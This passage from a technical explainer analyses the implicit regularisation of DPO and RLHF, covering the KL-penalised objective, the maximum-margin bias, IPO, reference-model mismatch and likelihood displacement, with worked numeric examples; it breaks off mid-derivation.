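# Implicit regularisation in preference fine-tuning of language models

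## Preference fine-tuning and implicit regularisation: the basics

Preference fine-tuning is a stage of training in which a language model learns from judgements about which of two answers is better. It usually comes after pre-training on a large body of text and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of given example responses. The practical reason for it, according to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), is that developers can often collect comparisons more easily than expert demonstrations.

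For theoretical purposes, the model is a policy, a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y to a prompt x. The judgements only partly determine this distribution. A model with billions of weights can produce far more responses than any dataset compares, so many policies agree with every recorded judgement. The policy that training reaches depends on the loss, the responses used in training and the optimiser, which is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Implicit regularisation is a tendency towards some solutions over others that comes from this procedure, while explicit regularisation is a penalty or constraint written into the objective. Preference fine-tuning usually involves both, and they are easy to confuse, so it helps to set out the explicit part first.

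### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l (the letters stand for "winning" and "losing"). In the standard pipeline the SFT model writes both responses and a human labeller picks one. Training needs a number to optimise, and the usual bridge from choices to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that people choose between two responses with probability

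P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. The response with the higher reward has a 73% chance if the gap is 1 and an 88% chance if the gap is 2. Only the difference in reward matters, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the predicted probabilities.

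A reward model is a network that estimates r. Developers often start it from the SFT model, add a linear layer that outputs a single number, and fit it by minimising the average of

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

over the dataset. This is ordinary logistic regression on reward differences.

The assumption that each response has one hidden score is strong. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference-learning methods, lists two ways it fails. People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no assignment of scores can reproduce that cycle. Annotators also differ from one another, and pairwise choices alone are not enough to identify the mix of preferences behind them. Most of the theory of preference fine-tuning still assumes the Bradley-Terry model.

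### The KL-penalised objective

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model and then trains the policy to score well on it. Its standard objective, for each prompt, is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π || π_ref),

where the expectation runs over responses from the policy π. The reference model π_ref is a fixed model, normally the SFT model from which preference training starts. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another: KL(p || q) is the sum over responses of p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)), and it is zero only when the two agree. The coefficient β sets the price of departing from the reference. This term is explicit regularisation in the plainest sense. Rafailov and colleagues justify it on the grounds that the reward model is accurate only near the distribution it learned from, and that without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-reward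 answers.

If the policy could be any distribution at all, the objective would have an exact solution:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerators, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. Rearranging the formula gives r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Putting this into the objective turns it into

β log Z(x) − β KL(π || π_opt).

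The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, when π equals π_opt.

For example, a prompt might have three possible responses, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 under the reference model and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, multiplying each probability by the exponential of its reward gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, and dividing by their sum, 2.15, gives about 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. The probability of the highest-reward response more than triples, but the second response is still more likely because the highest-reward response started at only 0.1. With β = 10, the policy stays close to the reference model (0.57, 0.31, 0.12). With β = 0.1, the highest-reward response has a probability above 99.9%, which approaches 100% as β goes to zero.

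The KL divergence depends on the order of its two distributions. The penalty above is the reverse KL, KL(π || π_ref), which averages over what the tuned policy produces. The forward KL, KL(π_ref || π), averages over what the reference model produces. Suppose the reference splits evenly between two responses and the tuned policy gives them 99% and 1%. The reverse KL is then 0.64 and the forward KL 1.61 (in natural-log units). As the 1% shrinks towards zero, the reverse KL approaches 0.69, while the forward KL grows without limit. The reverse KL can therefore be fairly small even when the tuned policy has dropped half of what the reference produces.

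Swapping the order of the policy and the reference in the KL penalty also changes the optimal policy, even at the same β. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives the optimum under the forward penalty as β π_ref(y|x) / (c(x) − r(x, y)), with c(x) chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. For the three responses above, this gives probabilities of about 0.27, 0.25 and 0.48, so the top response now leads by a wide margin.

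KL is also measured in both orders. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) relates the loss of earlier abilities to the forward KL, although the penalty in RLHF is the reverse KL. Its language-model experiments used binary task-success rewards, not human preferences. A claim that a method "stays close in KL" is incomplete unless it gives the order and the prompts used for the measurement.

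### From the closed form to DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Its loss follows from the closed form in a few lines. The rearranged formula expresses the reward through the policy that is optimal for it:

r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β log Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels. That is convenient, since computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response. What remains is a formula for the probability of each human choice in terms of the policy alone. Replacing π_opt by the policy in training, π, and maximising the likelihood of the recorded choices gives the DPO loss, the average over pairs of

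−log σ(m), with m = β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)).

The margin m is how much more the policy has raised the log probability of the preferred response than that of the rejected one, relative to the reference and scaled by β. In the worked case, the log ratios of the tuned to the reference probabilities are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23, which are the original rewards 0, 1 and 2 minus a constant, log Z = 0.77, consistent with the algebra. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) states that DPO has the same optimum as KL-penalised RLHF under the Bradley-Terry model, and that the reward DPO implies is determined only up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. This shift changes neither the predicted choices nor the optimal policy.

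Raheja and Pochhi, like much of the literature, say that DPO has an "implicit KL" constraint. "Implicit" means something different here than in "implicit regularisation", because the KL penalty was in the objective from the start and the algebra folds it into the loss, where β and π_ref still appear explicitly. Raheja and Pochhi add, however, that the constraint holds only at the optimal solution and that nothing in the loss enforces it during training. Real runs have finite data and stop after a finite number of steps, so the policy may never reach the closed-form solution, and its path during training depends on the procedure.

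The DPO paper contains an early sign of how much the training procedure can matter. The gradient of the DPO loss raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. Each pair is weighted by βσ(−m), so it has less effect once the policy ranks it correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a version without the weight, which pushes the same log-probabilities in the same directions but led to a very different model. On summarisation, that model degenerated, and one of its summaries of a forum post was little more than the word "when" repeated.

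### Where the training responses come from

SFT, DPO and policy-gradient training can all start from the same model. They differ in whose responses they learn from.

SFT minimises the average of −log π(y|x) over responses from an outside source, such as human writers or another model. This trains the model to write like that source, even if it would never write that way otherwise.

DPO normally works offline, from a dataset of response pairs that stays fixed while the policy changes. In the original recipe, the reference model generates both responses and labellers compare them, which keeps the data close to what the policy produces at the start of training. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, people would rather reuse public preference datasets, whose responses often come from other models. When the model that generated the responses is not available, they first run SFT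 on the preferred responses and use the resulting model as the reference.

Policy-gradient training, the usual way to carry out RLHF, is on-policy, meaning that the current model writes the responses. The update raises or lowers the probability of each response according to its score. In the notation of Shenfeld and colleagues, the loss is the average of −A(x, y) log π(y|x) over responses sampled from π. The advantage A(x, y) is the reward of a response relative to the other rewards for the same prompt, so it is negative for responses that scored below average. This loss differs from the SFT loss in the source of the responses and in the presence of negative coefficients. DPO also lowers the probability of rejected responses, but it trains on fixed data, as SFT does. Comparisons between SFT and reinforcement learning often change both factors at once, so attributing a result to one of them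 requires a further experiment.

### What the judgements leave open

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, the reference policy gives each a probability of 1/3, β is 1, and the dataset holds one comparison, in which A is preferred to B. The DPO loss then depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's. Policies that give A, B and C probabilities of (0.60, 0.20, 0.20), (0.30, 0.10, 0.60) and (0.03, 0.01, 0.96) all have a margin of log 3 and a loss of 0.29, even though the last almost never gives the response that the labeller preferred. A real dataset leaves the same kind of freedom on a much larger scale, and the training procedure determines which of the policies with the same loss is reached.

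A minimal example of such a choice is a model with two weights, x and y (here not a prompt and a response), trained on the single equation x + 2y = 5. The points (5, 0), (3, 1), (1, 2) and infinitely many others satisfy it exactly. The gradient of the squared error (x + 2y − 5)² is always a multiple of (1, 2), so gradient descent moves along a straight line in that direction and meets the line of solutions at a right angle. From (0, 0) it ends at (1, 2), and from (2, 0) it ends at (2.6, 1.2). Each endpoint is the solution nearest to the start, even though the loss doesn't penalise distance.

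Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, state the general result for linear models with more weights than data points. If the loss has a finite minimum, as squared error does, and gradient descent reaches zero loss, it reaches the zero-loss solution closest to its starting point in Euclidean distance. This is because every gradient is a linear combination of the data vectors, so the weights can move only in directions those vectors span. The step size and the use of random subsets of the data don't change the endpoint, and neither does momentum if the weights start at zero.

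*On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) contrasts this with ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squared size of the weights. In the example, a penalty of strength λ gives the solution (1, 2) multiplied by 5/(5 + λ), which no longer fits the equation exactly and is the same from every starting point. The implicit effect keeps the fit exact and depends entirely on where training began. That dependence is attractive for preference fine-tuning because training begins at the reference model.

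Applying this example to a language model raises three complications, one of which is the optimiser. *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (2017) shows that nearly all non-adaptive methods, when they start from zero, find the same minimum-norm solution on least-squares problems. Adaptive optimisers such as RMSprop and Adam instead rescale each weight's step by the typical size of its gradient, and *Blockwise Adaptivity* (2019) notes that they tend towards solutions whose largest weight is small. On x + 2y = 5, the rescaling cancels the factor of 2, so both weights move equally from the origin towards (5/3, 5/3). The original DPO experiments used RMSprop by default. *Watch Your Step* (2026) argues that the learning-rate schedule can also matter for Adam.

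Results for linear models may not extend to networks. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (2020) proves that gradient descent finds the solution nearest to its starting point for a linearised network, meaning a first-order approximation around the initial weights. It says it is unclear whether this holds without the approximation. Fine-tuning makes small changes to the weights, so the approximation is more plausible there than in training from scratch, though still inexact.

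Finally, the DPO loss has no finite minimum on pairs that the model can fully separate, because each increase in the margin lowers the loss further. Gradient descent therefore has no nearest minimum to converge to. For linear models, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent on such a loss converges to the direction of the maximum-margin solution. How far the weights move then depends on when training stops, which is one reason early stopping can partly substitute for a KL penalty.

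### What "simple" and "conservative" can mean

The claim that training selects a "simple" or "conservative" solution can mean several things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

From here on, a conservative solution is a tuned policy whose output distribution stays close to that of the reference model. The term does not imply caution. If the reference model answers nearly every question, a tuned model that refuses half of them is not conservative, because its output distribution is far from the reference model's.

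Closeness in the weights is a separate matter and can be measured in several ways. Suppose two weights, x and y, start at zero and must satisfy x + 2y = 5. The solution with the smallest Euclidean change is (1, 2). The solution (0, 2.5) is farther from the origin but sparser, because it changes only one weight. The solution (5/3, 5/3) minimises the largest change to any single weight. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, also distinguish between an update that changes few parameters and one determined by a few preference pairs, and argue from a linearised model that DPO produces both.

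A small change in weights can cause a large change in outputs. For example, a policy might choose between two responses with log-odds of 100u + 0.01v, where the weights u and v both start at zero. Raising u by 0.05 moves the probability of the first response from 50% to 99.3%. Raising v by 50, a change a thousand times as large, moves it only to 62%. Real networks also have directions of high and low sensitivity, so one can infer little about behaviour from the size of an update without knowing its direction. In experiments with task-success rewards, Shenfeld and colleagues found that neither the magnitude nor the sparsity of the weight change consistently tracked how much a model forgot, whereas the KL divergence did.

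"Simple" can also describe the feature the tuned model relies on. Suppose that one model generated all the preferred responses in a dataset and another generated all the rejected ones, and that the first opens with a greeting 80% of the time and the second 30%. A rule that picks the response with the greeting, and chooses at random when both or neither have one, agrees with the labels 75% of the time while ignoring the rest of each response. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) shows that using such a fixed pair of generators introduces systematic biases of this kind into preference data, and that a feature predicts the labels better as the gap between the generators widens. A policy that learns the greeting may have changed few weights and stayed close to the reference model on most prompts. It is simple by every measure so far, even though it has learned to add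 a greeting rather than to give better answers.

The remaining sense is flatness of the loss. A solution is flat if small changes to its weights barely raise the loss. Flatness cannot explain anything in the two-weight example, because the squared error has the same curvature at every solution. With the DPO loss, flatness is hard to interpret. The curvature of −log σ(m) with respect to the margin m falls from 0.25 at m = 0 to less than 0.01 at m = 5, so a run can reach a flatter region just by training for longer and enlarging its margins, while the policy moves further from the reference.

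## The maximum-margin bias of the DPO loss

DPO uses a logistic loss, and gradient descent on a logistic loss tends towards a maximum-margin solution even when the objective contains no penalty. Soudry and colleagues established this for linear classifiers, and Sasaki and Sato extended the result to DPO. The result describes the direction in which the weights move, but how far they move matters more for how close the model stays to the reference model.

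### Gradient descent on separable data

A linear classifier with weights w gives example n a margin of w·x_n, where x_n already includes the sign of the label. The data are separable if some w makes every margin positive. Since the logistic loss then has no finite minimum, the weights grow without limit and only their direction can settle. Soudry and colleagues prove that, with a small enough step size, gradient descent after t steps has reached

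w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t).

Here ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1, and ρ(t) is a remainder that stays bounded for almost every dataset. The direction of w(t) therefore approaches that of ŵ. Of all unit vectors, the one in the direction of ŵ maximises the smallest margin in the dataset, hence the name "maximum margin".

The bias arises because an example's weight in the gradient falls off roughly as e^(−margin), so an example with a margin of 10 has less than 1% of the weight of one with a margin of 5. Late in training, nearly all parameter movement comes from the examples with the smallest margins, known as support vectors, and they alone determine the final direction.

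This limiting direction is the same from every starting point, unlike the endpoint under squared error, but training approaches it slowly. The loss shrinks in proportion to 1/t, while the error in the direction shrinks only in proportion to 1/log t, so halving that error requires squaring the training time.

Soudry and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a convolutional network to classify images. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003 and the validation error from 12.4% to 8.9%, while the norm of the last layer's weights doubled and the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. The theorem explains the rise in validation loss, because growing weights make the network more confident in its remaining mistakes. This does little harm in a classifier, where only the sign of the output determines the answer, but a language model samples from its probabilities,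 so the size of the weight change affects the text it generates.

The result also depends on the optimiser. In their experiments, using momentum or training on random subsets of the data did not change the limit, but Adam did not reach the maximum-margin direction even after two million epochs on a small dataset. Gunasekar and colleagues later showed that the limit of AdaGrad, another adaptive method, can depend on the starting point and the step size. Since developers usually train language models with Adam or a variant of it, the theorem describes an idealised version of their procedure.

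### From preference pairs to support pairs

Sasaki and Sato start by linearising the DPO margin around the initial weights θ₀. For a small weight change Δθ, the margin of pair i is approximately

m_i ≈ Φ_i·Δθ, with Φ_i = β(∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x)),

where both gradients are taken at θ₀. There is no constant term because training starts at the reference model, where every margin is zero. The vector Φ_i, the gradient feature of the pair, has one entry per weight and points in the direction that raises the pair's margin fastest. With this approximation the DPO loss becomes ordinary logistic regression on the features. The starting model still matters, since it determines the features.

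The next step is to assume separability, meaning that some weight change gives every pair a positive margin. A model with far more weights than pairs can usually satisfy this. It fails if the data contain the same pair with both labels, because the two features are then Φ and −Φ. When training takes very small steps, the accumulated change after time T is

Δθ(T) = Σ A_i(T) Φ_i,

where A_i(T) is the sum over training of the pair's gradient weight σ(−m_i). Every pair starts with a gradient weight of one half. A pair whose margin grows quickly soon stops adding to its total, while a difficult pair keeps adding. By the theorem of Soudry and colleagues, the direction of Δθ approaches the maximum-margin direction u, a combination of the features of the support pairs alone.

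An example with two parameters and three pairs shows this. Pair A has the feature (1, 0), pair B has (0, 2) and pair C has (2, 2). All three have equal weight at the start, so the first step points along the sum of their features, (3, 4), which normalises to (0.6, 0.8). The shortest vector that gives every pair a margin of at least 1 is (1, 0.5), which gives A and B margins of exactly 1 and C a margin of 3. The limiting direction is therefore about (0.89, 0.45). Pair C has the longest feature and the largest influence on the first step, but it does not contribute to the limit, because (1, 0.5) is A's feature plus a quarter of B's.

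The table follows gradient descent on this example, with time meaning the number of steps multiplied by a small step size.

| Time | Weights | Angle from the limit | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | close to (0, 0) | 26.6° | 2.08 |
| 10 | (2.3, 1.9) | 12.6° | 0.12 |
| 100 | (4.6, 3.0) | 6.6° | 0.013 |
| 1,000 | (6.9, 4.1) | 4.4° | 0.0013 |
| 1,000,000 | (13.8, 7.6) | 2.3° | 0.000001 |

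By time 10 the loss has fallen by 94%, but the direction has completed only about half of its turn. Pair C's share of the accumulated gradient weight has dropped from a third to 7%, and at time 1,000 it is about 2%.

### How many pairs support the solution

Sasaki and Sato call the reliance on a few pairs data-level sparsity, and they bound the number of support pairs, s. Let λ be the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products Φ_i·Φ_j, and let γ be the smallest margin that the unit vector u achieves. Each support pair has a margin of exactly γ, so their margins add up to sγ. This total is the inner product of u with the sum of their features, so it cannot exceed the length of that sum, which is at most √(sλ). Therefore s ≤ λ/γ².

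The derivation is correct, but the bound is trivial. All n pairs, including those that drop out, have a margin of at least γ along u, so their squared margins sum to at least nγ². This sum is at most λ, by the definition of the largest eigenvalue. The bound λ/γ² is therefore always at least n, and the number of support pairs cannot exceed n anyway. In the example, which has three pairs, the bound is 13.

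For 100 pairs from the Anthropic HH-RLHF dataset of human preferences, Sasaki and Sato report ratios of 14.6 for GPT-2 Small and 11.3 for GPT-2 Medium, and conclude that at most 14 and 11 pairs, respectively, support the solution. These counts are unreliable because the ratio, as they define it, cannot be below 100 for 100 pairs. Theory does not guarantee a small number of support pairs either. If the features of all pairs were at right angles to one another, every pair would be a support pair, and in a model with billions of weights, many features could be nearly at right angles.

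Their direct measurements of A_i on 1,000 pairs are better evidence. If all pairs had equal totals, the top 10% of pairs would hold 10% of the accumulated gradient weight.

| Model and dataset | Share held by the top 10% of pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, HH-RLHF | 11% after 1 epoch, 29% after 100, 40% after 1,000 |
| GPT-2 Medium, HH-RLHF | 11% after 1 epoch, 32% after 100, 44% after 1,000 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 12% after 1 epoch, 42% after 2, 52% after 3 |
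| Mistral-7B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 11% after 1 epoch, 40% after 2, 44% after 3 |

Preference fine-tuning of large models commonly lasts one to three epochs. After one epoch the totals are nearly equal, so in the linearised model the weight change points roughly along the unweighted sum of all features. This is the direction of the first gradient step, (0.6, 0.8) in the example, and not the maximum-margin direction. After three epochs the 7–8B models are somewhere in between, with a tenth of the pairs accounting for about half of the total.

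Even this concentration is only indirect evidence for a maximum-margin solution, because the difficult pairs end up with the largest totals under any loss whose gradient shrinks as a pair becomes well fitted. A direct test would measure the angle between the weight change and the maximum-margin direction. The difficult pairs may also include the mislabelled ones, and then a solution that depends on them may not be good.

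### Sparse features and interference between tasks

The other half of Sasaki and Sato's argument concerns the entries of each feature. The two responses in a pair often begin with the same words. The model predicts these shared tokens from the same context, so their gradients are identical and cancel in Φ_i. An SFT gradient comes from only one response, so it has no such cancellation.

On 1,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, whose preference labels come from GPT-4, between 91% and 95% of the entries of a representative DPO feature were near zero, compared with 4% to 20% for SFT. The contrast appeared in all five models tested, from GPT-2 Small with 124 million parameters to Gemma-2-9B. Scale may explain part of the contrast, because the DPO feature includes the factor β and the SFT feature does not, so a fixed cut-off for "near zero" would count more of the DPO entries.

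Sparse features do not guarantee a sparse total update. If each support pair involves 7% of the weights, fifteen pairs with almost no overlap can cover all of them. Sasaki and Sato's theorem assumes that most entries of each feature are exactly zero. They also infer from the bound on λ/γ² that there are few support pairs, but the bound does not imply this. How many weights real preference training changes is an empirical question.

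Their practical interest is in model merging, where developers add the weight changes from separately trained models. Merging works best if the change for one task has little effect on the other. They measured interference by the inner product between the update direction for one task and the average feature of another. On GPT-2, this product was 11 to 35 times smaller for DPO than for SFT, across two model sizes and two pairs of tasks (helpfulness with harmlessness, and helpfulness with UltraFeedback).

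The factor β and the shorter DPO features probably account for some of that gap too. The two tasks also overlapped less under DPO on a measure that does not depend on scale. Their sets of the 1% most active weights overlapped by 49% to 68% under SFT and by 11% to 25% under DPO. When Sasaki and Sato merged GPT-2 Medium models, the loss of performance was two to four times smaller with DPO, a much smaller advantage than the inner products suggest.

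The linear approximation may not hold throughout the training of large models, and the sparsity of the features is an assumption based on observation. One source of sparsity is the cancellation of text that the two responses share. If the responses differ in topic or format from the first word, this cancellation does not occur, and this source of sparsity may weaken or vanish.

### A short path in weights and a long one in outputs

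The maximum-margin solution is conservative only for a fixed margin M. Moving the weights in the maximum-margin direction gives every pair a margin of at least M over the shortest possible distance, M/γ, but both M and this distance grow for as long as training continues. In the example, at time 1,000, pairs A and B have margins of 6.9 and 8.3, while pair C, which stopped contributing long before, has a margin of 22. With β = 0.1, a margin of 22 means that the log-odds between the two responses have moved by 220 from the reference model. The objective also does not limit the effect on responses outside the dataset, which depends on how sensitive their probabilities are to the same weight change.

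β does not supply the missing limit. It multiplies every feature, so changing it rescales all the margins together and leaves the maximum-margin direction unchanged. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, reached a similar conclusion from the probabilities, without any assumption about weights or optimisers.

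Suppose people prefer one response to another 80% of the time, and the dataset reflects this. The DPO loss is then lowest when the margin m satisfies σ(m) = 0.8, which gives m = log 4, or about 1.39. The log-odds between the two responses move by 1.39/β from their reference value, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. If the preferred response wins every time, the Bradley-Terry model can reproduce a probability of 1 only with an infinite reward gap. The optimal margin is then infinite and remains so when divided by β, so the optimal policy gives the rejected response a probability of zero for any β.

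Small samples of preference labels are often unanimous, even though the underlying preferences seldom are. If 80% of labels favour the better response, three labels will all favour it about half the time, and a single label is always unanimous. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, note that some public datasets have just one label for each pair, and show that the minimiser of the DPO loss on such data is independent of the reference model for every positive β. This situation is the same as separability in the theorem of Soudry and colleagues, and it arises whenever no label contradicts another and the model is flexible enough.

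The drift shows up in Sasaki and Sato's own run on 100 pairs with GPT-2 Medium. The average gap in log-probability between the preferred and rejected responses widened from 11.7 after one epoch to 54 after 100 epochs and 129 after 1,000. (The log-probability of the preferred responses fell as well, an effect called likelihood displacement.)

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also argue that RLHF may suffer less from the same data because part of its regularisation comes from a reward model that never fully fits that data. The reward model has the same infinite target, but in practice developers regularise it and it underfits, so the rewards stay finite and the KL penalty can balance them. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

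Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), gives the margin a finite target. In the notation used here, its loss is the average of

(m − 1/2)².

The best margin under IPO is 1/2 for a pair with unanimous labels and 0.3 for one with an 80–20 split, whereas the DPO targets are infinity and 1.39. Since a margin of 1/2 moves the log-odds by 1/(2β), β controls the size of the move even with one label per pair. On the three pairs above, no weight change gives every pair a margin of exactly 1/2. The IPO loss is lowest at about (0.17, 0.17), where the margins are 0.17, 0.33 and 0.67. Pair C still affects this solution because its margin is above the target, and the penalty for overshooting keeps the other two below it.

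According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues found that DPO was prone to overfitting in synthetic experiments with a few possible responses, and that IPO could avoid it. But IPO's target still depends on the coefficient β. When Hu and colleagues trained a three-response policy with a coefficient of 0.00001, both DPO and IPO put essentially all the probability on the most preferred response, although the underlying preferences corresponded to probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

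In practice DPO models usually stay related to their reference, and this must be due to the training procedure. Early stopping, weight decay and a limited number of steps all prevent the policy from reaching the degenerate minimum. However, Hu and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF need not have the same solution under such a constraint, because the derivation of DPO assumes that the policy can be any distribution. In a small experiment, they added the same penalty on the size of the policy to both objectives. The two solutions agreed almost exactly without the penalty and moved further apart as its strength increased. The constraint that makes DPO usable on one-label data therefore also weakens the claim that DPO solves the KL-penalised problem.

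### Pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly

The reference model is the starting point for training, and it also determines when DPO treats a pair as learned. The margin measures improvement over the reference, so a policy can have a large margin on a pair and still give the rejected response the higher probability. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, call the resulting drop in the gradient "premature satisfaction".

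In the paper's example, β is 1 and the reference model's log-odds for the preferred response are −3, which makes the rejected response 20 times as likely. Training has raised the policy's log-odds to −1, so the rejected response is still nearly three times as likely. However, the margin is now 2, and the gradient weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.12. A loss without a reference model would give the pair a weight of 0.73.

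The fading gradient delays the correction but does not prevent it. For a single pair with a feature of length one, DPO takes about 22 units of training time to bring the log-odds from −3 to 0, while the loss without a reference takes about 4. With unlimited training on separable data, DPO would rank every pair correctly, but real runs stop long before that, as the measurements above show. The delay depends on β. At β = 0.1, the gradient weight for this pair is still 0.43 when the log-odds reach zero, and the delay becomes severe only for pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly by dozens of log units. Such gaps can occur with long responses, because their log-probabilities are sums over hundreds of tokens.

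Pairs in which the reference model gives the rejected response the higher probability are common. Yuan and colleagues examined the UltraFeedback training data with three reference models based on Llama-3-8B. Stronger references produced fewer such pairs, but the share was still about 45% even for a model already trained on preferences with SimPO, a method that uses no reference model.

Their remedy, HyPO, treats the reference log-odds as zero whenever they are negative and leaves the other pairs unchanged. They report an average relative improvement of 41% over DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, two instruction-following benchmarks. On the affected pairs, however, the loss no longer favours staying near the reference model.

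Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, draw a stronger conclusion from the same kind of pair. By the closed form of the KL-penalised objective, the log-odds under the optimal policy are the reference log-odds plus the reward gap divided by β. With reference log-odds of −3, a reward gap of 2 and β = 1, the optimum is −1, so RLHF itself ends with a policy that favours the rejected response. Their theorem states that DPO and RLHF have equivalent objectives if and only if this never happens, which requires

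log(π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) > −(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))/β

for every pair in the data. Where the condition fails, they argue, RLHF settles on its compromise while DPO goes on maximising its advantage over the reference. The policy can then get stuck in a region where the loss has fallen but the ranking is still wrong.

The inequality is a sensible check on a reference model, because it identifies the pairs on which the optimal policy disagrees with the labellers, but it is harder to accept as a criterion for equivalence. A reward gap of 2 means that people choose the preferred response 88% of the time. If the labels show that 88–12 split, the DPO loss is lowest at a margin of 2, where the policy's log-odds are −1. This is exactly the RLHF optimum, even though the inequality fails. If every label agrees, the best DPO margin is infinite, so DPO departs from the RLHF optimum for that reward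 gap whether or not the inequality holds. The departure in Yang and colleagues' argument therefore seems to come from unanimous labels, the problem that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues had identified, rather than from the reference model's mistakes. Yang and colleagues themselves note that a policy that favours the rejected response can be the correct balance between reward and KL divergence.

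## Where offline preference updates move probability

In Sasaki and Sato's long run on 100 pairs, the gap between preferred and rejected responses kept widening while the preferred responses became less likely. The DPO loss allows this. When both responses in a pair lose probability, other responses must gain it, usually ones that no labeller has judged. The model's architecture and the form of the gradient determine which ones gain.

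### How both responses can become less likely

The DPO margin depends only on the difference between two log-probabilities, so lowering both by the same amount changes neither the margin nor the loss. Suppose both responses start at a log-probability of −100, and training takes the preferred one to −120 and the rejected one to −140. With β = 0.1, the margin rises from 0 to 2 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13, but the preferred response becomes almost 500 million times less likely.

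Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, define likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses while training lowers the loss. Displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

A fall in the preferred response's probability can be correct. In the closed-form optimum of the KL-penalised objective, a response gains probability only if its reward exceeds β log Z(x), a kind of average reward under the reference model. If both responses in a pair fall below that level, the optimal policy makes both less likely and better responses more likely. But a preference pair contains no information about which other responses are better, so DPO may shift the probability to any of them, including worse ones.

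### The squeezing effect

At each position in a response, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, worked out what happens when training lowers one token's probability.

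Let p be the vector of current probabilities and e_y the vector with a 1 for token y and 0 for all others. The gradient of log p(y) with respect to the logits is e_y − p, where the −p comes from the normalising sum in the softmax. A gradient step of size 1 that lowers log p(y) therefore adds p − e_y to the logits. The logit of every other token rises by that token's current probability, so the most likely of them rises the most.

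The table shows the effect of one unit step on four tokens.

| Update | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Push D down | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| Push A down | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Push B up and D down | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.003 |

Lowering D's probability raises A's by 0.10, although D started at only 0.01. Nearly all of A's gain comes from B and C, which the update did not target. This is called the squeezing effect. For a softmax classifier with fixed input features, Ren and Sutherland prove that the target always falls and that the most likely of the other tokens always rises. If the starting distribution is uniform, all the other tokens gain equally, and if it is sharply peaked, all of them except the most likely one lose.

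The effect is stronger when the token being pushed down is already unlikely. When the update pushes down a likely token such as A, the probabilities of B, C and D all rise. The model's own responses consist mostly of likely tokens, while responses from people or other models contain more unlikely tokens such as D. Ren and Sutherland offer this as one reason why DPO tends to work better on a model's own responses.

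### When the normalising terms cancel

DPO pushes the preferred response up at the same time, which changes the result. Shared opening words have no effect, since their gradients cancel. At the first token where the two responses differ, the model still predicts both from the same text, so the change in the logits is

(e_w − p) − (e_l − p) = e_w − e_l,

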